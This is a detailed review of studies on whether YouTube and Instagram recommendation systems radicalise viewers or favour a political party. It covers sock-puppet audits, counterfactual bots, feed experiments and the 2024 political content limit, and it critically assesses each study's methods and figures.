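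Early research dealt with politics less than the size of the debate suggests. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* covers 23 studies from 2013 to 2021. Seven concerned extremist content and two looked at radicalisation as a process. Most of the others dealt with subjects such as vaccines, pseudoscience and videos unsafe for children.

Some of the best-known early audits used accounts with no viewing history. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022) summarises two of them, in which about 5% and 16% of recommendation paths led from moderate to extreme channels. Haroon and colleagues argue that such audits probably underestimate the problem, because YouTube cannot personalise recommendations for an account it knows nothing about. But the percentages count available paths, which real viewers may seldom take. YouTube also began recommending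 borderline videos less often in 2019, so accurate studies from before and after that change can reach different results.

### Who watched extreme channels

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues, used browsing records from 2016 to 2019 for a representative panel of more than 300,000 Americans. On average, people did not watch more radical content as a session went on or as the months passed. Those who watched it also tended to read similar material on other sites. Between 36% and 41% of views of alternative and extreme videos came from links outside YouTube.

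One contrary result was that people who watched two, three or four far-right videos in quick succession went on to watch more of them. The recommender might have given too much weight to the burst, or the burst might have reflected a change in the person's interests. The records were not enough to tell which explanation was right, because they did not include the recommendations YouTube had displayed.

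Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to record both the YouTube videos that 1,181 Americans watched from July 21 to December 31, 2020, and the videos YouTube suggested beside each one. *Science Advances* published the study, *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, in 2023.

The researchers used existing lists to classify 322 channels as alternative and 290 as extremist. They defined alternative channels as those that try to legitimise discredited views by presenting them as marginalised. Most channels on both lists were on the right. The alternative category is broad, and Joe Rogan's channel alone accounted for 21.8% of the time participants spent on alternative channels. The extremist list included the channel of David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader.

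During the study, 15% of participants watched at least one video from an alternative channel, 6% watched at least one from an extremist channel, and 44% watched at least one from a mainstream news channel. Just 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist ones. People already subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 92.9% of views of alternative channels. The equivalent figure for extremist channels was 84.7%.

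Many had also held hostile attitudes for some time. Most participants had answered questions about sexism in a 2018 survey. The researchers' model predicts that a person with the lowest hostile sexism score would spend 0.4 minutes a week on alternative channels, and a person with the highest score would spend 383 minutes. The link is a correlation, but the survey came two years before the viewing, so YouTube's recommendations in 2020 cannot have caused the attitudes it measured.

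Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit holes by applying four conditions in turn.

| Condition, added to those above it | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the previous one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
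| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1.0% of participants reached an extremist video in a way that met all four conditions.

The last two conditions make the definition strict. It excludes someone who found an alternative channel through a recommendation in 2018, subscribed and then watched it for two years, although critics of YouTube had described something close to this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the susceptible audience may have formed before 2019, and they treat their figures as a lower bound. They add that even a low rate can do damage on a platform as large as YouTube.

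YouTube's recommendations depended strongly on the video a person was watching. Other alternative videos made up 47.9% of the suggestions beside an alternative video, but were very rare beside mainstream news or ordinary entertainment. This suggests that in 2020 YouTube was serving an existing interest in these channels much more often than it was creating one.

### Accounts that follow every suggestion

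Browsing records depend on what people choose to click. To see where the recommender would take someone who only followed its suggestions, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, ran 100,000 sock-puppet accounts, which were browser profiles not logged in to Google. The researchers divided the profiles into five groups, from very left to very right, and seeded each profile by playing 100 videos from its group for 30 seconds each. They then recorded each profile's homepage and followed its Up Next suggestions for 20 videos.

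The audit scored individual videos by who had shared them on Twitter:

$$\text{slant} = \frac{R - L}{R + L}$$

*R* and *L* are the numbers of well-known conservative and liberal accounts that those Twitter users followed. The score runs from −1 to +1, and a video beyond 0.6 in either direction counts as very left or very right.

Both ends of the spectrum saw mostly co-partisan videos at the top of the homepage.

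| First recommendation on the homepage | Very-left accounts | Very-right accounts |
|---|---|---|
| From the account's own group | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| From the account's side, including milder videos | 77% | 81.7% |
| From the other side | 16.2% | 8.3% |

These results are good evidence of a filter bubble, but in an extreme case, since few real people watch 100 strongly partisan videos in a row. Across the first eight recommendations, roughly the number that fits on the screen, the co-partisan shares fell to 57.2% and 68.7%.

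The evidence for a rabbit hole was much weaker. Over 20 Up Next videos, the average slant of very-left videos moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts, and that of very-right videos from +0.77 to +0.79 for very-right accounts. These changes are statistically significant, as even small changes would be with 100,000 accounts, but they are too small for a viewer to notice. Very-right accounts did see very-right videos more often as they went on, with the share 37% higher at the end than at the start, while very-left accounts saw no steady rise.

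Haroon and colleagues also checked recommendations against lists of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had considered radical, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic. Videos from these channels made up 1.2% of recommendations after one video and 2.5% after ten, then became less common, but 36.1% of the accounts encountered at least one. A small share of recommendations can reach many accounts because each account receives many recommendations. If each recommendation had a 2% chance of coming from the lists, a run of 20 would include at least one about a third of the time. The lists range from QAnon and white identitarian channels to socialist and religious conservative ones, so a listed channel is not necessarily extremist.

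According to the abstract of the 2022 preprint, YouTube directed users to "increasingly radical content". The abstract of the version published in 2023 reports no meaningful increase in ideological extremity and keeps only the finding about the listed channels. People still cite the preprint, which has a more striking title, for the stronger claim.

### Counterfactual bots

An audit of this kind shows what the recommender offers, but not how much of a person's viewing it causes. Someone who watches far-right videos might have found them without recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment designed to separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's own preferences.

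They started with the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022. From these they chose 125 viewing histories to copy. Of these, 93 contained a lot of far-right viewing, which was true of only about 1% of the histories that included news, and 32 were centrist. For each history, the experiment worked like this:

1. Four bots, each logged in to a Google account with no watch history, watch the same 60 videos that the real person watched, in the same order. YouTube now has the same information about all four.
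2. One bot, the control, carries on with the next 60 videos from the person's real history.
3. The other three stop imitating the person and rely on the recommender. One always plays the top suggestion beside the current video. Another picks at random from the first 30 suggestions there, and the last picks at random from the first 15 on the homepage.
4. The researchers give each video a partisan score based on its channel, and compare the control with the other three bots over the second 60 videos.

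The difference is the part of the person's partisan viewing that the recommender would not have produced by itself:

$$\text{preference} = y_{\text{control}} - y_{\text{recommender}}$$

Suppose positive scores are right-leaning, the person's own next 60 videos average 0.20, and the bot following the top suggestion averages 0.12. The preference term is the difference, 0.08, and YouTube's top suggestions were more moderate than the person's own choices. If the bot had averaged 0.25, the recommender would have been pushing the person further right.

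In the experiment, the recommender's choices were usually more moderate. The estimated preference term was 0.029 for the top suggestion, 0.016 for randomly chosen suggestions beside the video and 0.047 for the homepage. For scale, the standard deviation of channels' partisan scores was 0.08. The term was larger for people who had watched more far-right videos and close to zero for centrists. It would have changed over the 60 videos if following recommendations led steadily towards the extremes, but it did not. Viewers of far-left channels showed a similar pattern in a separate test.

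The experiment also helps explain the bursts in the earlier browsing records. The gap between the person and the bots grew after several far-right videos in a row, which fits a change in the person's interests better than an overreaction by YouTube.

A second experiment measured how long past viewing affects YouTube's recommendations. Bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist viewer's history. Within about 30 videos of the switch, their sidebar recommendations looked the same as a centrist's. The homepage changed more slowly, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90 videos. When bots watched 120 far-right videos before switching, those recommendations disappeared from the sidebar just as fast, but the homepage took longer to change.

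The control in this experiment is a person who uses YouTube normally, recommendations included, so the experiment cannot show what people would watch if YouTube had no recommender. Averages can also hide what YouTube recommended. If 3 of 30 suggestions are far-right, a bot that chooses at random will play one a tenth of the time, while a person who wants them can play one every time. The recommender would then appear to have a moderating effect on average, even though it had supplied every far-right video the person saw.

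Hosseinmardi and colleagues also note that their browsing records cover only desktop computers, that their bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and that scoring by channel ignores differences between a channel's videos. None of these limits seems likely to reverse the result, but the lack of phone data matters because people may watch differently on phones.

### Whether YouTube leans towards one party

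Some of the researchers behind the 2024 TikTok audit had already tested whether YouTube's recommendations leaned toward one party. For *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023), Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues created 360 accounts between December 13, 2022, and January 3, 2023. They used 36 phones in the United Arab Emirates and routed the internet connection through the United States. They listed each account holder as a man aged between 30 and 40.

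Each account watched videos in three stages of 30. The first stage used videos from one of six classes: far left, left, centre, "anti-woke", right or far right. The second used videos from an assigned second class, and in the third the account played whatever was at the top of the homepage. After every video, the researchers recorded the top 20 homepage recommendations.

In the first stage, most of the politically classified recommendations matched what the account was watching. The asymmetry appeared in the second stage. The researchers counted how many videos an account had to watch before recommendations from the new class outnumbered those from the old one and stayed ahead.

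| Change of viewing | Videos needed, on average |
|---|---|
| Far left to far right | 29 |
| Far right to far left | 2 |
| Left to right | Not reached after 30 |
| Right to left | 1 |

In the last stage, the recommender tended to return accounts to the centre, pulling them away from the far right more strongly than from the far left. The team repeated the test of the two extremes six months later and again found a difference.

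YouTube's political recommendations to new accounts leaned left before the accounts had watched anything. Only 3% of all recommendations to these accounts were in the News & Politics category, and of those 51% were centrist, 42% left-leaning and 6% right-leaning. These percentages come from a small sample. The 272 accounts with usable homepages received 5,440 recommendations, of which about 163 were political and perhaps ten of those were right-leaning. The comparison of switching speeds also used only ten accounts for each pair of classes.

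#### Bias, quality rules or labels

YouTube's quality rules could produce the same pattern without any rule about party. If its evaluators rated more far-right than far-left videos as misleading or intolerant, YouTube would demote more far-right videos, and recommendations for them would be hard to get and would disappear quickly.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested part of this explanation by comparing the titles and transcripts of millions of videos with 17,689 headlines that fact-checkers had rated false or unproven. At the looser of two thresholds, 0.0537% of videos closely matched a headline. They concluded that false claims were spread evenly across the classes and could not explain the lean.

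The audit's own figures are less even than that. The share of matching videos was 0.0785% for the right and 0.0588% for the left. For the far right it was 0.0676%, and for the far left 0.0441%. At the stricter threshold, the right's share was about 17 times the left's, though both were tiny. The test would also count a video that debunks a false headline, because the video and the headline use much the same words. Most importantly, YouTube's evaluators consider much more than whether a video repeats a fact-checked claim, and the company also ranks established news sources higher. Quality rules therefore remain a plausible cause of at least the difference between the extremes.

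Another problem is that Ibrahim and colleagues took their labels from earlier studies that categorised whole channels and put late-night talk shows on the left. An account watching "left" videos therefore received a lot of entertainment and comedy. If YouTube kept recommending celebrity interviews and comedy monologues, it would appear to be keeping the viewer in a left-wing bubble. Similarly, Joe Rogan's podcast is classed as "anti-woke", though much of it is not about politics.

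Popularity could also explain some of the lean. Videos in the left class had more total views than those in any other class. Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for the number of videos in each class, but a recommender that responds to engagement would favour the class with the most views even if every class had the same number of videos. They later tested a series of popularity models for TikTok, but the YouTube audit included none.

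A fairer test would compare channels of the same kind. Haroon and colleagues came close by seeding just over 30 accounts with videos from MSNBC, a left-leaning cable news channel, and a similar number with videos from Fox News. In both groups, the top homepage recommendation almost always matched the channel's side. The test was small, but it suggests that YouTube matched recommendations to viewers of mainstream partisan news about equally well on either side. If so, the asymmetry that Ibrahim and colleagues found may come mainly from fringe channels and from how the researchers classified entertainment.

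#### Two audits with opposite conclusions

Haroon and colleagues concluded from their own audit that YouTube had a right-wing bias.

| | Haroon and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 100,000 browser profiles, not logged in | 360 new Google accounts on phones |
| Seeding | 100 videos | 30 videos, then 30 from an assigned second class |
| What decided a video's label | The politics of Twitter users who shared it | The category of its channel |
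| Accounts with no partisan history | Centrist accounts: 44.4% of top recommendations right or very right | New accounts: 42% of political recommendations left, 6% right |
| Accounts with mixed viewing | Homepages leaned right after equal amounts of very-left and very-right viewing | Left-leaning histories were harder to leave |

A third study also found a rightward lean, according to Liu and colleagues. For this 2022 Brookings Institution study, Brown and others asked volunteers to log in to their own accounts and follow recommendations for more than 20 steps. The recommendations leaned slightly to the centre-right, whatever the volunteer's politics.

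The studies may disagree because YouTube changed between them, but the labels are at least as likely a cause. A score based on Twitter depends on who shares YouTube links there, so a popular science video would count as right-leaning if conservatives shared it more than liberals did, regardless of its content. The channel categories have the opposite bias because they count talk shows as left-wing. Applying both methods to one set of recommendations would show how much of each lean came from the labels. Until then, the evidence does not support a confident claim that YouTube favoured either party.

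### Whether slanted recommendations change opinions

Audits cannot test whether recommendations change what people think, an assumption underlying the radicalisation debate. Liu and colleagues built a website that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos and controlled what it recommended. They recruited 8,883 Americans across four experiments.

In the first three, participants watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in all. Liberals and conservatives began with a video from their own side, and moderates with one chosen at random. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the last video for half the participants, while the rest saw an even split. Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site. They answered questions about the issue a week before and again right afterwards,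 and the researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

Slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals who received them chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than liberals with balanced recommendations, and conservatives chose liberal videos 12 points less often. Opinions barely changed, with most estimated effects indistinguishable from zero. The first three experiments were large enough to detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04.

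The two exceptions were both in the third experiment, on the minimum wage. Slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative, and made moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. A shift of 0.05 is equivalent to one participant in five moving one step to the right on every five-point question. That is not trivial for 23 minutes of viewing, but the shift did not appear in the second experiment, which used the same issue with a different pool of participants.

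Slanted recommendations also affected how long people stayed. Among moderates, they added 7.3 minutes after a liberal first video in one experiment and cut 4.9 minutes after a conservative one in another. Liu and colleagues suggest that their "moderates" were somewhat liberal, so a run of conservative videos may have put some of them off. A company that wanted more viewing time would have a commercial reason to avoid such a mismatch, even if it had no interest in politics.

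The fourth experiment, in May 2024, tested the "rabbit hole" effect directly. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed at one level of extremity or became more extreme. The increasing extremity made no measurable difference to their opinions. The videos could still persuade people, since moderates who watched conservative sequences ended up more conservative than those who watched liberal ones.

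Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single session cannot show the effect of years of viewing, and that even a sample of this size could miss a small group of highly susceptible people. Opinions on guns and wages may also be firmer than opinions on less familiar subjects. The results count against the idea that YouTube quickly radicalises large numbers of ordinary viewers, but they provide little evidence about the small group that did most of the extreme viewing in the study by Chen and colleagues.

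Another experiment found larger effects. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* reports that putting videos in a biased order on a YouTube simulator shifted opinions among 1,463 US voters. The researchers biased the order deliberately, so the result concerns what a platform could do and is not evidence that YouTube has done it.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Most earlier test accounts were used only to watch YouTube. Real people also read news on other sites, many of which send data to Google. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation Recommendations*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) are testing whether this reading affects what YouTube recommends.

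The researchers use six groups of sock puppets. Four groups each read articles from news outlets of one leaning (extreme left, left, right or extreme right), a fifth reads articles that fact-checkers have linked to misinformation, and the sixth reads nothing. The accounts that read articles visit 20 a day for five days, and then every account opens YouTube's homepage. The researchers run the test in Chrome, which allows tracking by default, and in Brave, which blocks it.

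The first results cover misinformation and 100 accounts. In Chrome, recommended videos became slightly more similar to known false claims after the accounts were used to read the articles, by 0.0134 on a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1. There was no such increase in Brave. The difference between browsers suggests that tracking affects recommendations, but the effect is small, and an accurate video can resemble a false claim because it discusses the same subject. Chouaki and colleagues have not yet labelled the videos' political leanings. If reading partisan news does change recommendations, earlier audits missed part of the personalisation that real viewers get.

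Audits of Shorts have mostly studied topics rather than parties. Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, compared still images and captions from chains of recommended Shorts, and found that chains starting from politically sensitive topics behaved differently from those starting from general categories. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) found that recommendations drifted from Asian political disputes towards entertainment. Neither audit compared Democratic and Republican videos. If Shorts moves viewers away from politics altogether, the older worry about rabbit holes would apply less, and political creators on both sides would have more reason to complain about reach.

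*From institutional journalism to political extremes* was published in November 2026, but its bots collected YouTube's French news recommendations during the 2022 presidential campaign, so its findings describe an older recommender. The bots started from the National News section without any viewing history and let autoplay choose the next four videos. A similar test with American news would show YouTube's default choices more clearly than the roughly 163 political recommendations that new accounts received in the audit by Ibrahim and colleagues.

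## Instagram: experiments and the limit on political recommendations

Much of the best evidence on Instagram comes from experiments that changed what real users saw, whereas the TikTok and YouTube audits relied mainly on artificial accounts. The largest feed experiment took place during the 2020 election and needed Meta's cooperation. It measured how ranking affected the amount of political content in people's feeds but did not establish which party gained. Later studies, which were smaller and mostly done without Meta's help, looked at the limit on political recommendations that Instagram introduced in 2024 and largely lifted in 2025.

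### The chronological feed experiment of 2020

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested what happens when people no longer see a ranked feed. Survey invitations appeared at the top of users' feeds in August 2020, as Iyer (2023) explains in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The researchers asked participants, all US adults, to complete five surveys, share data on their activity in the app and allow tracking of their internet use elsewhere.

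The Instagram sample had about 21,000 people, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Researchers randomly assigned each person to keep the ranked feed or see the newest posts first from September 24 to December 23. They ran a parallel experiment on Facebook, and accounts of the study often focus on the larger effects found there. The figures for both platforms come from the Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*.

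| | Instagram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Political content as a share of the feed | 5.3% | 13.5% |
| Change in that share with a chronological feed | +4.8% | +15.2% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources as a share of the feed | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Change in that share with a chronological feed | +22.1% | +68.8% |
| Uncivil content as a share of the feed | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Change in that share with a chronological feed | No decrease | −43% |

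Instagram's ranking had an amplification ratio of about 0.95 for political content (1/1.048) and 0.82 for untrustworthy content (1/1.221), relative to the chronological feed. The ranked feed therefore showed slightly less political content in 2020, while the newer audit of X found that X's ranking amplified it. The absolute difference on Instagram was small. If the ranked feed had 53 political posts per thousand, the chronological feed had about 56.

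Iyer describes the change in untrustworthy content on Instagram as not statistically significant. The paper's abstract, which is the better authority, reports an increase on both platforms, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on the 22.1% figure.

These figures are shares of what people saw, and people with the chronological feed spent much less time in the app. Someone who looked at 10% fewer posts would have seen fewer political posts in total, even though politics made up a larger share of their feed. A chronological feed might therefore not bring activists the extra viewers they hope for.

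The experiment also provides little evidence about partisan skew on Instagram. Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed showed Facebook users more content from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences, but they report no such result for Instagram in their abstract. The share of posts about politics doesn't measure skew, because a feed could keep that share at 5.3% while replacing one party's posts with the other's.

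Another limit is that the experiment reordered the feed, at a time when Reels had only just launched in the United States. Americans now spend most of their time in the app on Reels, where a chronological order would make little sense.

### Why attitudes did not change

After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in their positions on issues, their dislike of the other party or their political knowledge. Iyer adds that turnout did not differ either.

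One reason may be that three months is too short. Another is that the experiment changed only the participants' own feeds. Their friends still had ranked feeds, which influenced what those friends saw and shared. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises the related objection that ranking may change what people post. If creators have learned that angry posts do well, participants with chronological feeds will still receive them.

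People with the chronological feed partly replaced Instagram's recommender with those of other apps. Iyer reports that they spent 36% more time on TikTok, or 2.19 hours over the study, and 20% more on YouTube, or 5.63 hours.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that switching US users of X from a chronological to a ranked feed shifted their views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching users from a ranked to a chronological feed had no comparable effect, partly because they kept following conservative accounts they had discovered through the ranked feed. Guess and colleagues tested only the switch away from a ranked feed, so their result doesn't show whether Instagram's recommender had influenced people's views before the experiment began.

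*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), a newer paper from the 2020 project, reports a more specific experiment, which cut the content people saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70% on both platforms. On Instagram, these sources were public accounts that repeatedly published misinformation. The cut had no measurable effect on the many outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance.

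That is less surprising given how little of this content most people saw. If it made up 1.3% of a feed, as in the chronological experiment, a 70% cut would remove about nine posts in every thousand. The same paper found that exposure was highly concentrated, so the average effect could be close to zero even if a few heavy viewers changed their minds. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a misinformation researcher considered the evidence the most rigorous so far but warned that large platforms might use it to clear themselves of blame.

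The 2020 project also tested removing political ads, and *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found no measurable effect.

Meta's involvement in the project is a fair concern, but not a reason to discard the results. Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, judged the studies rigorous but thought Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Meta's influence over the research questions could matter here because the main Instagram results concern polarisation and misinformation, not whether the recommender treated the two parties equally.

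### The emergency changes during the experiment

Meta changed its systems while the experiment was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, partly to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The original paper did not report these changes. The people who kept the ranked feed therefore had an unusual version of it for part of the study.

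Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Facebook data to estimate how much this mattered. From November 3, 2020 to March 8, 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower. The experiment had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in Facebook's ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop, and it applied throughout the experiment, the gap without them would have been about 22%:

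$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.409}{1 - 0.24} \approx 0.22$$

The real adjustment is probably smaller, because the experiment started almost six weeks before election day. The two studies also defined untrustworthy sources differently, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation could have affected their estimate.

Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that another alternative to the standard ranking might have produced different results. That caveat is about the feed they gave the treatment group, so it doesn't address the objection that the standard ranking itself changed partway through the study.

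The comparison between a chronological feed and the ranking Meta used that autumn is still fair, because users were randomly assigned and both groups lived through the same election. But it is harder to generalise the results to an ordinary month, when the ranked feed may have looked less responsible. How much this matters for Instagram is unknown, because the 24% estimate uses only Facebook data.

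### Reach under the political content limit

In spring 2024, political creators began reporting that fewer people were seeing their posts. More than 200 signed an open letter asking Instagram to make the limit opt-in. Accountable Tech, which organised the letter and campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, tried to measure the drop in audience.

Accountable Tech's *Meta's Political Content Limit Causes Steep Drop in Reach for Accounts* (2024) uses private statistics from five accounts: Hillary Clinton, the feminist media account @feminist, the LGBTQ groups GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, and Field Team 6, which registers voters. Together they had almost 13.5 million followers. For each of the 11 weeks from March 8 to May 24, the account holders supplied their total reach and how many posts, stories and reels they had published.

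Accountable Tech divided reach by the number of items, fitted a straight line to each account's weekly figures, and expressed the slope as a percentage of the first week's value. On average, reach per item fell by 6.5% of that value each week. Multiplying this by the ten weeks after the first gave the 65% decline reported in headlines.

The 65% therefore describes a fitted trend, and it depends heavily on the first week. If an account reached 200 people per item in the first week and exactly 100 in each of the next ten, the method would give a 23% decline over the period, even though reach stayed constant from the second week on. The study began on International Women's Day, when several of these accounts would likely do unusually well.

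Accountable Tech also had only about ten days of data from before the rollout, which it dates to the week of March 18. The group could not go back further because Instagram shows accounts only three months of statistics.

The most serious gap is the lack of comparison accounts. Reach on Instagram rises and falls for everyone, as a Meta spokesperson argued when Bloomberg asked about the study. With comparison accounts, the estimate would be

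$$\text{effect of the limit} = \text{change for political accounts} - \text{change for similar non-political accounts}$$

Accountable Tech's data don't show whether cooking and sports accounts also declined over the same spring. If they had lost 40%, the limit would explain at most about 25 of the 65 percentage points. If they had lost nothing, the case against Meta would be much stronger.

Comparing each account's reach among followers and non-followers would also have helped. The limit did not apply to followers, so reach among them should have fallen much less. Instagram gives creators both numbers, but the study used the total. The limit could have directly caused the whole decline only if non-followers made up at least 65% of these accounts' reach at the start. That is plausible for reels but less so for stories, which mostly go to followers. An account that posted more stories as the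 weeks passed would also have lowered its average reach.

Accountable Tech's study cannot show whether the limit reduced progressives' reach more than conservatives'. The group sought participants on both sides, but only left-leaning accounts volunteered (Clanton 2024, *Progressive Instagram accounts saw 65% less reach after Meta curbed political content*). If creators who felt suppressed were more likely to volunteer, the study would also tend to overstate the average loss of reach.

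Ky Polanco, a co-founder of @feminist, told Clanton that an average post reached about 1 million people, while one about abortion reached about 300,000. Likes and comments had not fallen. The lost viewers may have been mostly non-followers, who react less often than followers do. But abortion posts may also interest fewer people. It would be a better test to compare them with the account's abortion posts from before the limit than with its other posts.

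The limit probably reduced some accounts' reach, since that was its purpose. Mosseri told Bloomberg that Instagram did not think it was "our place to amplify political news" and gave abortion, Gaza and the presidential election as examples. It remains uncertain how much reach was lost and how the loss was divided between the parties.

#### A test with more accounts

*Instagram Shadowbans* (Shao, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, includes the comparison groups that Accountable Tech lacked. It covers 163,179 posts from 312 accounts in 14 groups, including Democratic politicians, Republican politicians, gun rights supporters, LGBTQ accounts, news outlets, cooks and cat accounts.

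Shao trains a neural network to predict how many likes a post will get. If the predictions become less accurate after a policy change, the relationship between posts and likes has changed. Shao then checks how much the data themselves changed, to try to separate the effects of a new ranking system from those of new behaviour by users and creators.

The results suggest that the February 2024 limit reduced the distribution of politicians' posts. This is better evidence than falling trend lines for five accounts, but it is still indirect because it relies on likes. Likes depend on how many people see a post and how many of them like it, and both could change quickly in an election year like 2024.

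Shao also found signs of reduced distribution for pro-Palestinian accounts, but not for Zionist accounts with similar rates of engagement. The signs began within about a week of the Hamas attack on October 7, 2023, four months before Instagram announced the limit, so the announced limit cannot explain how they started. The war is a difficult confounder because it simultaneously changed what people posted about Gaza and who was paying attention.

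### Turning political recommendations back on

Derksen's *Effects of Political Content Recommendations on Instagram*, presented at the European Political Science Association's 2025 conference, describes a large field experiment on the limit. The researchers randomly assigned some Instagram users to opt back in to political recommendations. They then surveyed participants over several months of the 2024 campaign about their political knowledge, emotional experiences with politics and satisfaction with Instagram. They also documented how the setting affected content in the Feed, Reels and Explore.

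This design avoids most of the problems with Accountable Tech's study. News events and seasonal dips affect both groups equally. The design also tests a narrower change than the 2020 experiment did, because people who opt in keep the ranked feed and gain only the political posts that the limit had excluded.

The conference abstract describes the design but reports no results. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists 2025 work by Derksen and Guess among platform experiments that affected political knowledge but had limited effects on attitudes. If that is the same experiment, its results broadly agree with the 2020 results on attitudes but differ on knowledge. The paper mentions the work only in a line of its literature review and gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show how much political content the setting added or whether people liked Instagram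 more or less as a result.

The experiment also measures only the limit's effect on individual viewers. A few thousand people opting in will not restore a creator's audience, and any creators who stopped posting about politics in the spring of 2024 would have left less political content for the opted-in group to see. Removing the limit for everyone could therefore have a larger effect.

#### When the setting did not hold

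Any study of the setting depends on Instagram keeping the option users choose. On June 26, 2024, the day before the first presidential debate, Instagram switched users back to the limit, according to Accountable Tech. People who chose "Don't limit" again found that the setting had reverted when they next opened the app. Andy Stone, Meta's communications director, called this an error.

The timing is weak evidence of intent, though it made creators suspicious. The fault affected the setting for political content as a whole, and nobody has shown that it affected one party's supporters more. But the fault weakens the argument that the limit was the user's choice, because for a time even people who had found and changed the setting could not rely on it. It would also reduce the measured effect in an experiment like Derksen's if the people assigned to opt in were back under the limit without noticing.

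#### What following political creators does

People discover creators partly through recommendations, so the limit's largest political effect might come from people not following accounts they would otherwise have found. Chmel and colleagues tested the effects of following such accounts. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators from August to December 2024. Some of these creators mostly covered politics, while others mostly covered subjects such as food or fashion and occasionally discussed policy. Another group of participants followed creators who almost never mentioned politics.

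The encouragement worked best on participants who could earn $20 every two weeks by answering quiz questions about the creators' non-political videos. They watched 11 to 15 more videos per creator than the control group did. Around election time, people who followed either kind of progressive creator held policy views about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than those of people who followed non-political creators. People assigned to the mainly political creators were also several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris.

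Reordering posts from accounts people already followed made no detectable difference to their politics in the 2020 feed experiment, but Chmel and colleagues did find a difference after people spent several months with five new creators. Limiting recommendations of unfamiliar political accounts could therefore matter more than reordering posts from familiar ones. This is an inference, because Chmel and colleagues paid people for their attention and did not test Instagram's recommendations.

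Following the creators did not noticeably change the political mix of the other content participants saw. This is consistent with a recommender that gives five new follows little weight compared with years of earlier behaviour. But the researchers had viewing records only from YouTube and, for 119 people, TikTok, so for Instagram they relied on what participants remembered.

Some of the authors manage the programme that supported many of these creators. They helped design the experiment but had no access to the data, which the academic authors analysed.

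### Reels and political leaning since 2025

Instagram began recommending political content again in January 2025, but the announcement does not show how much of it people now see. Shao notes that a new policy does not necessarily return the recommender to its state before February 2024. Showing that it did would require the same measurements before, during and after the limit.

Researchers can, in principle, audit Reels for partisan skew. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based organisation, did so before Germany's federal election in February 2025. Five test users with different political interests each scrolled for 30 minutes a day over five days. Political content about the election made up 36.6% of the videos Instagram recommended, and some users received more of it than others.

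Those numbers do not transfer to the United States. Germany has several competing parties, five users are too few to estimate a small lean, and Instagram had started the January change in the United States only weeks earlier. A US version of the study could use matched Republican-seeded and Democratic-seeded accounts, as the 2024 TikTok audit did. It could also include a sample of uploads, which that audit lacked.

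*You See It, They Don't* (Nutakki, Kempermann and Weber, 2026) studied a different question but offers limited evidence of how such accounts would behave. The researchers created four Instagram accounts, a man and a woman for each party, which followed politicians from that party but did not like, share or comment on anything. Each account's feed and suggestions still contained mostly posts that matched its party. Instagram evidently infers a political leaning from follows alone, but the researchers did not count the posts, so it is unknown whether the match was equally strong for both parties.

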